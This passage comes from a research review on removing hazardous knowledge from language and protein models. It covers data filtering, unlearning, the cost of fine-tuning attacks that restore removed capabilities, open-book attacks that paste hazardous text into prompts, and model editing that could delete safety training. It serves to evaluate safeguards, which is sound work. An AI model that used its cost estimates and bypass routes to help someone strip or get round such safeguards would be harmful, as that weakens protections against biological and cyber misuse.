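Harmless training also had more effect here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only, its mutation score for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a second set of viral data, the training closed 33% of the gap. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. The two experiments are compatible, because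 O'Brien and colleagues used encyclopedia articles, which are much further from virology than non-viral proteins are from viral ones. Together, they suggest that a filtered model's resistance to harmless training depends on how closely the new material is related to what the filter removed.

The study by Maiwald and colleagues may understate what filtering can do, because they trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. But it may overstate the protection, because they tried only one general kind of attack and another might take fewer resources. The study measured skill with viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to estimate the ability to cause harm from that skill.

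### Do larger models cost more to restore?

The table shows that recovery takes more training in larger models. If that trend continued, the safeguard would last longest in the most capable models. But Rathi and Radford found that their larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. Maiwald and colleagues note that this conflicts with their own result, in which the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size.

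The larger models needed more tokens to recover, although the researchers had expected them to need fewer because larger models generally learn faster. They did improve more with each step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind, and the bigger gap outweighed the faster learning.

Part of the conflict may come from how much pretraining data the two teams used, although differences between text and proteins could matter too. Rathi and Radford increased the amount roughly in proportion to model size, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Suppose that a model with 20 times as many parameters needs five times as many tokens to recover. If it also had 20 times as much pretraining data, the tokens needed for recovery, as a share of that data, fall to a quarter of the smaller model's share. If both models had the same amount of data, the share rises fivefold. The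 attacker's cost is the same in both cases, so the share can fall even as the dollar cost rises.

The evidence from the protein models is also weaker than the trend suggests. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing its 14–24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9, a range that includes the smaller model's 4.1–4.6, so the larger model may have needed more or fewer tokens than the smaller one. The clear increase in tokens comes between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

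Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle at much larger sizes. Between their two largest model sizes, the computing needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a protein model with 300 billion parameters would cost up to about $8,000. That might deter a curious amateur, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

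### What it costs to undo the Deep Ignorance filter

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four fine-tuning runs. If so, one run that changes all of the model's weights takes about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that undoing the filter's effect would cost less than $100.

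The estimate survives a rough check. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the computing needed is

6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 305 × 10^6 ≈ 12.6 × 10^18 operations

At the same speed as in the protein calculation, that takes a little over 10 hours and costs about $52. Even if the 17 hours refer to each run separately, it costs only $170.

At $50 for 10,000 steps, a safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs an attacker about $1.50 in computing to remove. The filter raises this to perhaps $50, which is roughly 30 times as much but still a small sum. Pretraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days on 128 chips, which would cost around $77,000 at $5 per chip-hour, so the attacker still spends less than a thousandth of what the model cost to train.

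### Is suitable data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap, but argue that the good training data an attacker needs to teach the missing subject may not be. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and estimate that collecting high-quality material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. If so, undoing the filter costs hundreds of times more than the computing alone.

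The $200,000 is a poor measure of that cost because it covers the tests as well as the text, and much of the work went into having experts write and check thousands of questions that an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 biology papers in their attack, which other scientists had already written for other reasons. An attacker would have to find and select such papers, and nobody seems to have measured how carefully. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort spent on such a dataset and its effectiveness is not well understood.

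The argument largely fails for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of data out of their estimate because most of the relevant sequences are already public. They also had little trouble identifying which ones to collect, since public databases record which organism a protein comes from.

The argument that attackers lack suitable training data is more convincing for the knowledge that developers most want to keep out of a chatbot. WMDP is a fairly harmless proxy for that knowledge. Dangerous instructions are harder to find, and a person without training can't easily tell correct ones from wrong ones. Someone who can assemble and check a reliable collection may already know enough to need the model's help less. For a novice working alone, the lack of data could therefore be a much greater obstacle than $50 of computing.

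But the novice may not have to work alone. Once someone has paid to make a dataset, others can use it to restore any number of filtered models. A skilled person could also fine-tune a model and publish it for everyone else to download. The cost of data protects an open model only as long as nobody with the necessary expertise is willing to share a dataset or a fine-tuned model, so a cost of $200,000 is a weaker reason to release a model than it first appears.

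Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or data. One of their results supports controls on data. At 650 million parameters, removing some virus families barely affected the model's ability with the remaining families, and the model didn't readily make up for the missing families by learning from others. Restricting data on a few dangerous families might therefore limit what a model can learn about them without harming the rest of virology. Such restrictions would work best for unpublished data, since people can keep copies of sequences that are already public.

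## How much safety does missing knowledge buy when a model can search and reason?

Instead of fine-tuning a filtered model, an attacker can paste the missing text into the prompt. To test whether filtering still helps in that case, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts from the WMDP forget set. Each question was meant to be one that experts could answer without the abstract, but that non-experts would find hard without it and trivial with it.

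The filtered models answered well on this open-book test, which supplied the hazardous text. Circuit breaking complemented filtering because it stopped models from using that text. No defence withstood a combined attack.

If filtering provides less safety than it seemed to, its ratio of safety to spillover is also worse. But the open-book test may exaggerate the loss, because the model was given the right paper and the abstract contained the answer. In a real project, the attacker or the model would have to find the relevant papers among thousands, notice where they disagree and combine them. A model that has never learned the subject might do this badly.

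### What a model adds to a search engine

O'Brien and colleagues add the caveat that if hazardous information is easy to search for, a person can use the search tool directly, so the model probably adds little. On this view, the open-book result isn't very worrying, because it only shows that the model can pass on what the attacker could have read.

More recent evidence suggests that models add a good deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The participants worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

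This counts against the caveat, but it doesn't show how much safety a filter would add. If the models helped because they knew biology that the novices couldn't find, a filter would remove much of the benefit. But they might instead have helped by explaining papers, planning the work and catching mistakes, and a filtered model with a search tool could still do most of that.

Suppose novices solve 10% of a set of tasks with a search engine, 40% with an unfiltered model, and 30% with a filtered model that can search. The unfiltered model adds 30 points over the search engine, and filtering removes 10 of them, a third of the added help. If researchers had estimated a safety-to-spillover ratio of 5 to 1 by assuming that filtering would remove all of the added help, the true ratio would be less than 2 to 1.

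Those numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have run the experiment with a third group of novices using a filtered model and a search tool. We would learn more about the value of filtering from that experiment than from another WMDP score. Like Zhang and colleagues' study, though, it would cover only work on a computer, not laboratory work.

### Can a model work out what it has lost?

A model without a search tool might still recover the missing knowledge by reasoning from what it has left, which Siddiqui and colleagues list among the open problems of capability control. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 well-known computer science algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network and Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. They made three open models, with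 4 to 12 billion parameters, unlearn each algorithm separately.

The unlearning used reinforcement learning on each model's own answers. An answer to a question about the algorithm earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards, a judge model found no sign of the algorithm in 90% to 96% of answers to test questions, depending on the model tested.

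Zhao and colleagues then gave each model programming problems that it could solve in time only with the lost algorithm or one equally efficient. The model could run code, submit a solution, get comments on a failed attempt from a second copy of itself, and try again. They ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description in plain language.

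| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10 of 20) | 38.8% (13 of 20) | 72.5% (20 of 20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6 of 20) | 13.3% (9 of 20) | 46.6% (16 of 20) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11 of 20) | 40.5% (14 of 20) | 73.2% (20 of 20) |

*Average share of successful trials, from Zhao and colleagues. Brackets give the number of algorithms that the model recovered at least once.*

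Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without hints. These included Strassen's method and most of the harder ones, but also a fairly simple way of finding the majority item in a list. Comments on failed attempts helped models succeed more often, but not recover any new algorithms. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they raised the average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the number of algorithms recovered stayed at ten.

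In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues did no unlearning and only prevented four models from writing the algorithm's name. The models' success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. Much of these models' apparent reasoning therefore seems to depend on recall, which is encouraging for efforts to make models less dangerous by removing knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could have invented, since unlearning may leave some knowledge behind. Dijkstra's algorithm had the lowest forgetting score in all three models, and Gemma recovered it in 88% of trials without a hint, so some of that success may have been memory. But unlearning can also damage the reasoning a model needs to solve the problem, which would lower the recovery rate. After Gemma unlearned one text-processing algorithm, its score on a mathematics competition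 fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. The models' success with detailed hints suggests that most of their programming ability survived, though perhaps not all of it for every algorithm.

The models are also small. Zhao and colleagues note that larger systems have already discovered algorithms that outperform the best human designs on selected tasks. Filtering takes away more of what larger models would have known, as Rathi and Radford found with medicine, but larger models are also better at working things out and using what they find. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for a dangerous subject.

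### Derivable, searchable and practised knowledge

Removing knowledge from a model offers the least protection when the model can both derive that knowledge and check it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the models could run their code and immediately see whether it worked, so they could guess repeatedly without risk. Much of mathematics and programming allows similar checking.

To keep a model from deriving a result, a developer would have to remove what *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) calls the forget-closure: every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate steps that imply it, and any longer chain of reasoning that leads to it. Yang ran no experiments and proposed the idea as a test of whether AI can make scientific discoveries, not as a safety measure. If the test became a standard benchmark for AI in science, as Yang hopes, better unlearning would also help capability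 researchers measure progress. In safety work, the closure of a dangerous virology result would probably include a lot of ordinary biology, so the developer would have to choose between leaving the model able to derive the result and removing knowledge that students and doctors need.

Biology also contains many facts that nobody can derive, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. A model that never read the paper can only guess, and it can't test the guess by running code. Removal should therefore work well against reasoning, but it fails as soon as someone supplies the paper, so its value depends mostly on how hard the text is to find. The step-by-step hints had the same effect on the algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered the inverse of a transform used in data compression on its own, but it did so in every trial with the hints.

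Some abilities come from practice and are hard to acquire by reading. A person learns to keep a cell culture alive by doing it. Similarly, the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied learned from millions of sequences to predict the effects of mutations, and pasting a virology paper into such a model would do nothing. Removing a practised skill protects better against search than removing a fact does, though fine-tuning can easily restore the skill in protein models. Practised skills are also hard to remove from a language model, because it picks up a skill such as debugging from a huge number of ordinary documents.

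Removing knowledge is therefore most useful against a novice who needs many obscure facts, doesn't know which ones, and couldn't recognise the right paper. An expert who can give a filtered model the papers gets most of the benefit of an unfiltered one, and may not have needed the help.

### Knowledge and propensity

At best, removing information from a model addresses only misuse that depends on precise knowledge. Filtering seems much less reliable against tendencies such as writing abusive text or going along with bad requests.

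O'Brien and colleagues discuss two teams that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data: Maini and colleagues, and Li and colleagues (not the team that built WMDP). Both teams found that after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues' own tests of Maini and colleagues' models were consistent with these findings.

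O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the need to understand bad behaviour applies only to propensities, not to scientific facts, which would explain their success with biology. Lee and colleagues' work on distillation fits this explanation, but the explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments differed in their models, filters and attacks as well as in what they removed. A better test would filter toxic text and virology from the same corpus and attack the resulting models in the same way.

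The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic and says that work on pretraining data shapes propensities as well as capabilities. The two views are compatible because developers can do more with data than delete it. Siddiqui and colleagues cite claims that modifying examples of unwanted behaviour, so the model learns to handle them, often gives better control than filtering them out. But training on modified examples teaches the model something, so the argument that removal only makes models weaker doesn't cover this kind of research.

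Removing virology knowledge doesn't make a model more honest or change what it tries to do. If the main danger is a system that acts against its developers' wishes, missing knowledge could at most limit the damage, and the most important knowledge to remove would probably be about computers rather than viruses.

### Cyber skill and ordinary programming

Cybersecurity is the hardest case for removal because the dangerous skill overlaps with coding, one of the most valuable things models do. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw in a program has to read the code, work out what it does with unexpected input and write code that triggers the flaw. A developer fixing the same flaw does nearly the same work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of how limiting capabilities can conflict with commercial aims.

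There is some evidence that a model can lose its knowledge of one subject and keep most of its other abilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with small extra components for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they switched a component off, the model became about as bad at that component's subject as a model trained on filtered data, while its performance on web text, mainstream code and general scientific papers stayed close to normal.

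But their cybersecurity data was about 40 million tokens of research papers, and they scored the model on how well it predicted such text. A model can be bad at predicting papers about attacks and still be good at finding bugs. WMDP's cybersecurity questions have a similar weakness because they test facts.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that programming knowledge is harder to remove selectively. Unlearning a single algorithm lowered scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, by about six points on average in two of the three models and raised them by about one point in the third. The loss may partly reflect crude unlearning, because mathematics scores fell too. Still, a developer who wanted to remove the ability to write exploits would have to remove far more than one algorithm.

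Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model from 2026, during training, according to the trade publication ITPro. The Decoder reported a big improvement in the model's coding. The blogger thezvi reviewed Anthropic's safety documentation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of the previous version, Opus 4.6.

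If the reduction successfully separated cyber skill from general coding ability, coding would improve while cyber skill stayed level. That pattern could also have other causes, such as training data that happened to favour other kinds of programming. Only a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction would show whether the reduction was responsible. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests.

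Cyber knowledge is also the easiest kind for models to rediscover, because an attacker's model can run an exploit and see whether it works, much as Zhao and colleagues' models tested their algorithms. A filter that removed every description of a type of attack might therefore protect for less time than one that removed an equal amount of virology, particularly against a strong programmer. Each unit of research probably improves safety less in cybersecurity, and researchers are more tempted to improve models' coding along the way.

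### What defenders and researchers lose

Apart from attackers, people who work closest to a dangerous subject, such as vaccine researchers and security teams, lose the most when developers remove knowledge of it from a model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so neither keyword filters nor coarse changes to a model's internal representations can separate them.

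The open-book weakness makes filtering less of a loss for legitimate researchers. A vaccine researcher usually has the relevant papers and can give them to a filtered model, which will read them competently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Adding circuit breaking would better protect against attackers who supply hazardous text, but it would also stop the vaccine researcher from using the model this way, so a developer can't fully have both the protection and this use in the same model.

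*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving hazardous knowledge in the model. During further pretraining, the developer puts a special marker before hazardous sentences, and later trains the model to refuse questions about them. The paper reports that refusals become more precise as the model keeps more of its knowledge of the hazardous subject. It also warns that the strongest unlearning method in its comparison produced wrong answers that might still contain usable hazardous information.

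Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse health questions without knowing much medicine, but it had to refuse the whole subject. Refusing some virology questions while answering others probably requires knowing some virology. That knowledge stays in the weights, so selective refusal suits closed models much better than open ones.

Safeguards that screen requests also hinder legitimate work. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested six safeguard configurations for biology assistants. Two passed a test of whether they intervened more often on risky requests than on harmless ones, but both passed because of the underlying Claude Opus model rather than the added safeguards. On 104 new pairs of matched requests, the safeguards still intervened more often on the risky ones, but they also interfered with more than 20% of the harmless ones, the limit Mahato had set.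 Removing knowledge from a model could therefore hinder biologists and still hinder them less than screening does, but a fair comparison would have to test both on the same requests.

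## How much does hazard filtering share with research on data quality?

If hazard filtering advances general capabilities, it probably does so through research on data quality, the search for training text that makes a model most capable. Researchers in both fields collect labelled examples, train a lightweight classifier on them and use it to score a web corpus. They then set a threshold and remove the documents that score above it, if they are filtering for hazards, or below it, if they are filtering for quality. Finally, they pretrain a model on the remaining text and test it.

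*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a well-known quality filter that produced the FineWeb-Edu corpus. The filter works much like the one O'Brien and colleagues built to remove hazardous biology text.

| Step | Hazard filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collect labels | Experts and a language model label about 198,000 documents | A language model scores 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 |
| Train a classifier | Fine-tune a small text-analysis model | Fit a linear regression to the output of a small text-analysis model |
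| Score the corpus | Check documents that contain at least two blocklisted terms | Check every document |
| Set a threshold | Drop documents that score above 0.0105 | Keep documents that score 3 or more |
| Retrain and measure | WMDP should fall and MMLU should hold | MMLU and similar tests should rise |

*Hazard filter from O'Brien and colleagues, in its two-stage form; quality filter from *The FineWeb Datasets*.*

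### How the quality classifiers work

FineWeb is a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To find its educational pages, the developers had Llama 3 70B score a random sample. They told it to concentrate on school-level knowledge, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific papers. They then trained a regression to predict Llama's score from a page's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Scoring the whole corpus took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. The pages that passed contain 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

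The developers compared the two corpora by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the margin above guessing rose by half.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that built WMDP) compared seven kinds of filter under the same training conditions. The best was fastText, a very simple classifier that scores a document from its words and pairs of adjacent words. Half of its 400,000 training examples were random web pages. The other half, the examples of good text, were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The filter kept the top-scoring 10% of documents.

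The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. A model trained on data selected by this filter averaged 41.0 across 22 tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. With Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the average was 35.7. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the filtered corpus. It scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the best earlier model with public training data, using 40% less training compute. Better filtering therefore produced a large capability gain in 2024, and any real improvement in filtering from hazard research could have been valuable.

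### Quality filtering since 2024

Later research has made quality filtering look even more like hazard filtering. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that learn to tell a small, high-quality collection from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding x in the good collection and in the web corpus. A document can score high because it resembles the good collection or because it is unlike most of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually improved test scores but often made models worse at predicting the good collection itself. They concluded that these filters work by rejecting poor text more than by finding text that matches the good examples. If the positive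 examples are hazardous papers instead, the same formula gives a hazard score, and the developer keeps the documents below the threshold.

Developers have also become more careful about choosing examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on language models for small devices, describes accepting examples only after they improved a model in training. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests classifiers across languages by training billion-parameter models. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) warns that someone could exploit a classifier's weaknesses to get propaganda into a training corpus.

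Filtering may even stop helping altogether. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. For a corpus of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered data would do best only after about 10^30 operations of training. That is about 2,000 times their figure for today's largest pretraining runs, and ten times the figure for 2030 in a forecast they cite. Quality filters, and any help with building them, should therefore remain useful for years.

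In the same experiments, large models learned something even from documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled at random, probably because related words still appeared together. This strengthens Rathi and Radford's concern that a large model could learn from the few hazardous examples a filter misses. Dropping quality filters would also leave much more text to check for hazards. The *DataComp-LM* filter produced a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, so a hazard filter for the full 240 trillion would have to screen about 63 times as many.

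### Which way the methods have moved

So far, much of the sharing has consisted of safety research using datasets and methods from capability research. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on a deduplicated version of the *DataComp-LM* corpus. Rathi and Radford used FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did badly on medical tests when trained on ordinary FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu's quality filter had concentrated the medical knowledge that they wanted to remove. Chen and colleagues tried fastText as one of their hazard detectors, and cite earlier work on using a model to select high-quality data.

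Shared tools are therefore weak evidence of spillover. If a safety team downloads a corpus, trains a standard classifier on a new label and publishes the result, a capability team learns little new. The research spills over only if it produces something that quality research lacked, or produces it sooner or with fewer resources than capability researchers would have. Three parts of hazard filtering might qualify: classifiers that work on single tokens, methods for handling bad labels, and data attribution, which traces a model's abilities to particular training examples.

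### Choosing tokens to make a model better

Filtering by token looks at first like safety research's own invention, but capability researchers published a version almost two years earlier. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, wanted to stop wasting training on tokens that teach a model nothing. They first trained a reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection. They then gave each token in the larger corpus an excess loss:

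excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Suppose the model in training has a loss of 5 on some token. If the reference model's loss is 1, the excess loss is 4, and the token is probably worth learning. If the reference model's loss is also 5, the excess is zero, and the token may be unpredictable, like a random serial number. The excess is also near zero for a token that both models predict easily, and training on it would add little. Lin and colleagues trained only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss.

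The other tokens stay in the model's input but don't count towards its training loss. Rathi and Radford later applied the same loss masking to medical tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested a hazard detector that uses almost the same subtraction as *Rho-1*. They trained one model to specialise in text about weapons, and flagged a document if this model predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The detector removes these documents, whereas *Rho-1* keeps the tokens for which the difference is large.

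Lin and colleagues further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages, with and without token selection. They reported average scores of 38.1% with selection and 21.6% without it on nine sets of mathematical and related questions. Some of that gain may come from the reference model's training data, half a billion tokens of mathematics that included synthetic text from GPT models.

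Recent comparisons suggest a smaller benefit, at least in fine-tuning. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on every token scored 16.7% on a mathematics test and averaged 40.8% on four general tests. With *Rho-1*'s selection, it scored 14.7% on mathematics and 44.9% on the general tests. Choosing tokens at random preserved general ability just as well, at 45.3%, but lowered the mathematics score to 11.3%. Capability researchers didn't need safety researchers to supply the idea of token selection, and they are still working on it. *ssToken* (2025) and *LightReasoner* (2025) both build on the idea.

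### Labels from sparse autoencoders

Rathi and Radford's way of labelling tokens is a better candidate for spillover. They couldn't easily ask people to mark millions of medical tokens, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a model's activations for a token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. The first half of a typical one calculates

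f = ReLU(W · (h − b) + c)

where h is the list of activations, W, b and c are learned values, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In an example from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only 8 of 6,144 numbers may be active for any token. Because so few are active at once, each of them, called a feature, often responds to one recognisable subject.

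Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and labelled the tokens in four steps:

1. A language model described each feature in words, and a second one picked out the medical descriptions. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, at four standard deviations or more above their average.
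3. They also marked any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This catches all of "insert the catheter", where a keyword search might catch only the last word.
4. They trained a much smaller classifier on the resulting labels, because running Gemma over a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much.

The small classifier reads each text in both directions because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on context. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, a bigger general-purpose model.

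A capability researcher could pick different features, perhaps those that respond to proofs or careful explanations, and train on the tokens that activate them. But it isn't clear that this would beat existing methods of selecting data for quality. *Rho-1* needs no labels, and it scores tokens by how much a model still has to learn from them, which suits a capability researcher's aims better than scoring them by subject. In the *DataComp-LM* comparison, fastText beat a classifier that used much richer embeddings, so a more sophisticated classifier doesn't necessarily filter better for quality.

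Feature descriptions can also be poor. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that only 11.5% of 200 manually checked features from a newer autoencoder had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description. Rathi and Radford guarded against this by discarding weak descriptions and requiring two features to agree. Medicine also has a distinctive vocabulary, which "text that teaches reasoning" lacks, and there may be no features that correspond to such text.

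### Working with bad labels

Rathi and Radford also found that they could do without the autoencoder. When they had Claude label whole sentences or documents and gave every token inside the same label, the token classifier was only slightly worse. In another test, they trained a larger model on labels from a tiny one. The larger model classified tokens better than the tiny one, but this didn't work for classifying whole documents.

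This could help when no stronger model is available to label the data, but data-quality researchers need it less because their mistakes do less harm. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reached an F1 score of only 82% against Llama's labels and still produced a large gain. If a quality filter wrongly discards a good page, plenty of others remain. A hazard filter has to catch nearly every hazardous document, so hazard researchers spend much of their effort on finding the last few, and that work is of little use for making a model more capable.

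### Data attribution

Data attribution is where the two fields want most nearly the same thing. Classifiers find text about a subject, whereas attribution methods try to measure directly which text makes a model better at it. A simple version uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. If a model takes one small training step of size η on an example z, its loss on a test question q changes by about

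−η · ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(q)

where ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(q) are the gradients of the loss on the example and on the question. When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes the model better at q. A hazard researcher would let q be a question about pathogens and remove the examples with the largest effect. With a mathematics problem as q, a capability researcher would keep them.

Rathi and Radford name influence functions, a more elaborate form of this calculation, as a direction for future work, as do Chen and colleagues. The difficulty is the compute required, since a pretraining corpus has billions of documents. A safety team that found a way to compute influence functions accurately and efficiently at that scale would solve a problem for everyone who selects training data. But capability researchers are already working on it. Chen and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that use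 influence functions to choose pretraining data for particular tasks. The spillover would therefore be the time the safety team saved those researchers, which could be substantial.

### Giving the agent another label

Automation makes it easier to switch from labelling hazards to labelling quality. A research agent that can build a virology filter can write a labelling prompt, train a classifier, choose a threshold and compare the resulting models. The same agent can work on data quality if someone changes the prompt and the test it tries to improve.

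Changing the prompt alone might achieve little. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing training text, and Chen and colleagues' most accurate hazard detector made a poor filter. In both fields, researchers have to train models to learn whether a filter works, so an agent's most reusable skill would be running these trials well.

Those trials probably take less compute for quality filters than for hazard filters. In *DataComp-LM*, training a model of about 400 million parameters takes 26 hours on an H100, compared with 3,700 hours for the smaller of its two 7-billion-parameter runs. Results at the two sizes correlated at 0.84 across ten methods. An agent could therefore try a hundred quality filters on small models with less compute than one large run, and expect the better ones to do fairly well at the larger size. Small models are a much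 weaker test of a hazard filter, because they learn too little about dangerous subjects for the filter to make much difference.

A company that wants agents to improve its training data can thus have them work on quality directly, with a faster and clearer signal than hazard research provides. This limits how much it would gain from a safety team's agents. A developer that couldn't build such agents itself would gain more than such a company if the safety team published them with code that anyone could adapt to a different label.

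### What adoption would look like

The best evidence of spillover would be a data-quality pipeline that adopted a method from hazard filtering, and a test showing that this method outperformed the pipeline's previous one with the same training compute. A shared corpus or a citation would be much weaker evidence.

There seems to be no published case of data-quality research adopting a method developed for hazard filtering. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) selects tokens to improve performance, but it uses its own scores, based partly on attention and relevance. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) chooses pretraining data from the *DataComp-LM* corpus using embeddings from ModernBERT, which hazard researchers also use but didn't create. The closest match to the autoencoder method is in *NExT-Guard* (2026), which describes training a token classifier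 on noisy labels from autoencoder features. That classifier is meant to screen a model's answers for harmful content, so this is still a safety application.

This absence is only weak evidence that nothing has spilled over. Rathi and Radford's paper dates from February 2026, so others have had little time to adopt its methods and publish results. Companies also disclose little about how they choose training data. Rathi and several of the researchers behind the earlier weapons filter worked at Anthropic, which trains commercial models, and teams there could share a useful classifier without describing it in a paper.

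## Can methods that locate and remove knowledge also add it, or remove safeguards?

Hazard filters and quality filters work on text, while other removal research works on the model itself. It tries to find or decide which weights hold a body of knowledge so that a developer can delete that knowledge. The same methods might also help people add knowledge, or delete a model's safety training instead of its knowledge of virology.

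### Finding a fact in a finished model

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches a finished model for a single fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a model that completes the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
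3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the activations that a few neighbouring layers produced in the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers were carrying the fact.

On average, Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects in early layers, so they made their edits there. They edited the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Their first method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, which stands for the subject, goes in, and W·k comes out with information about it. To change a fact, ROME finds an output v that makes the model give the new answer, and sets

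W_new = W + (v − W·k) · qᵀ

where q is a list of numbers for which q · k = 1. Multiplying out gives W_new · k = v, so the model now retrieves the new answer. For any other subject k′, the output changes by (v − W·k) multiplied by q · k′. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a q that keeps this change small for most subjects. The later method, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

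The formula works the same way whether v stands for a correction, a falsehood or a refusal to answer, so editing could be a clear case of one tool that both adds and removes knowledge.

### Location is a poor guide to editing

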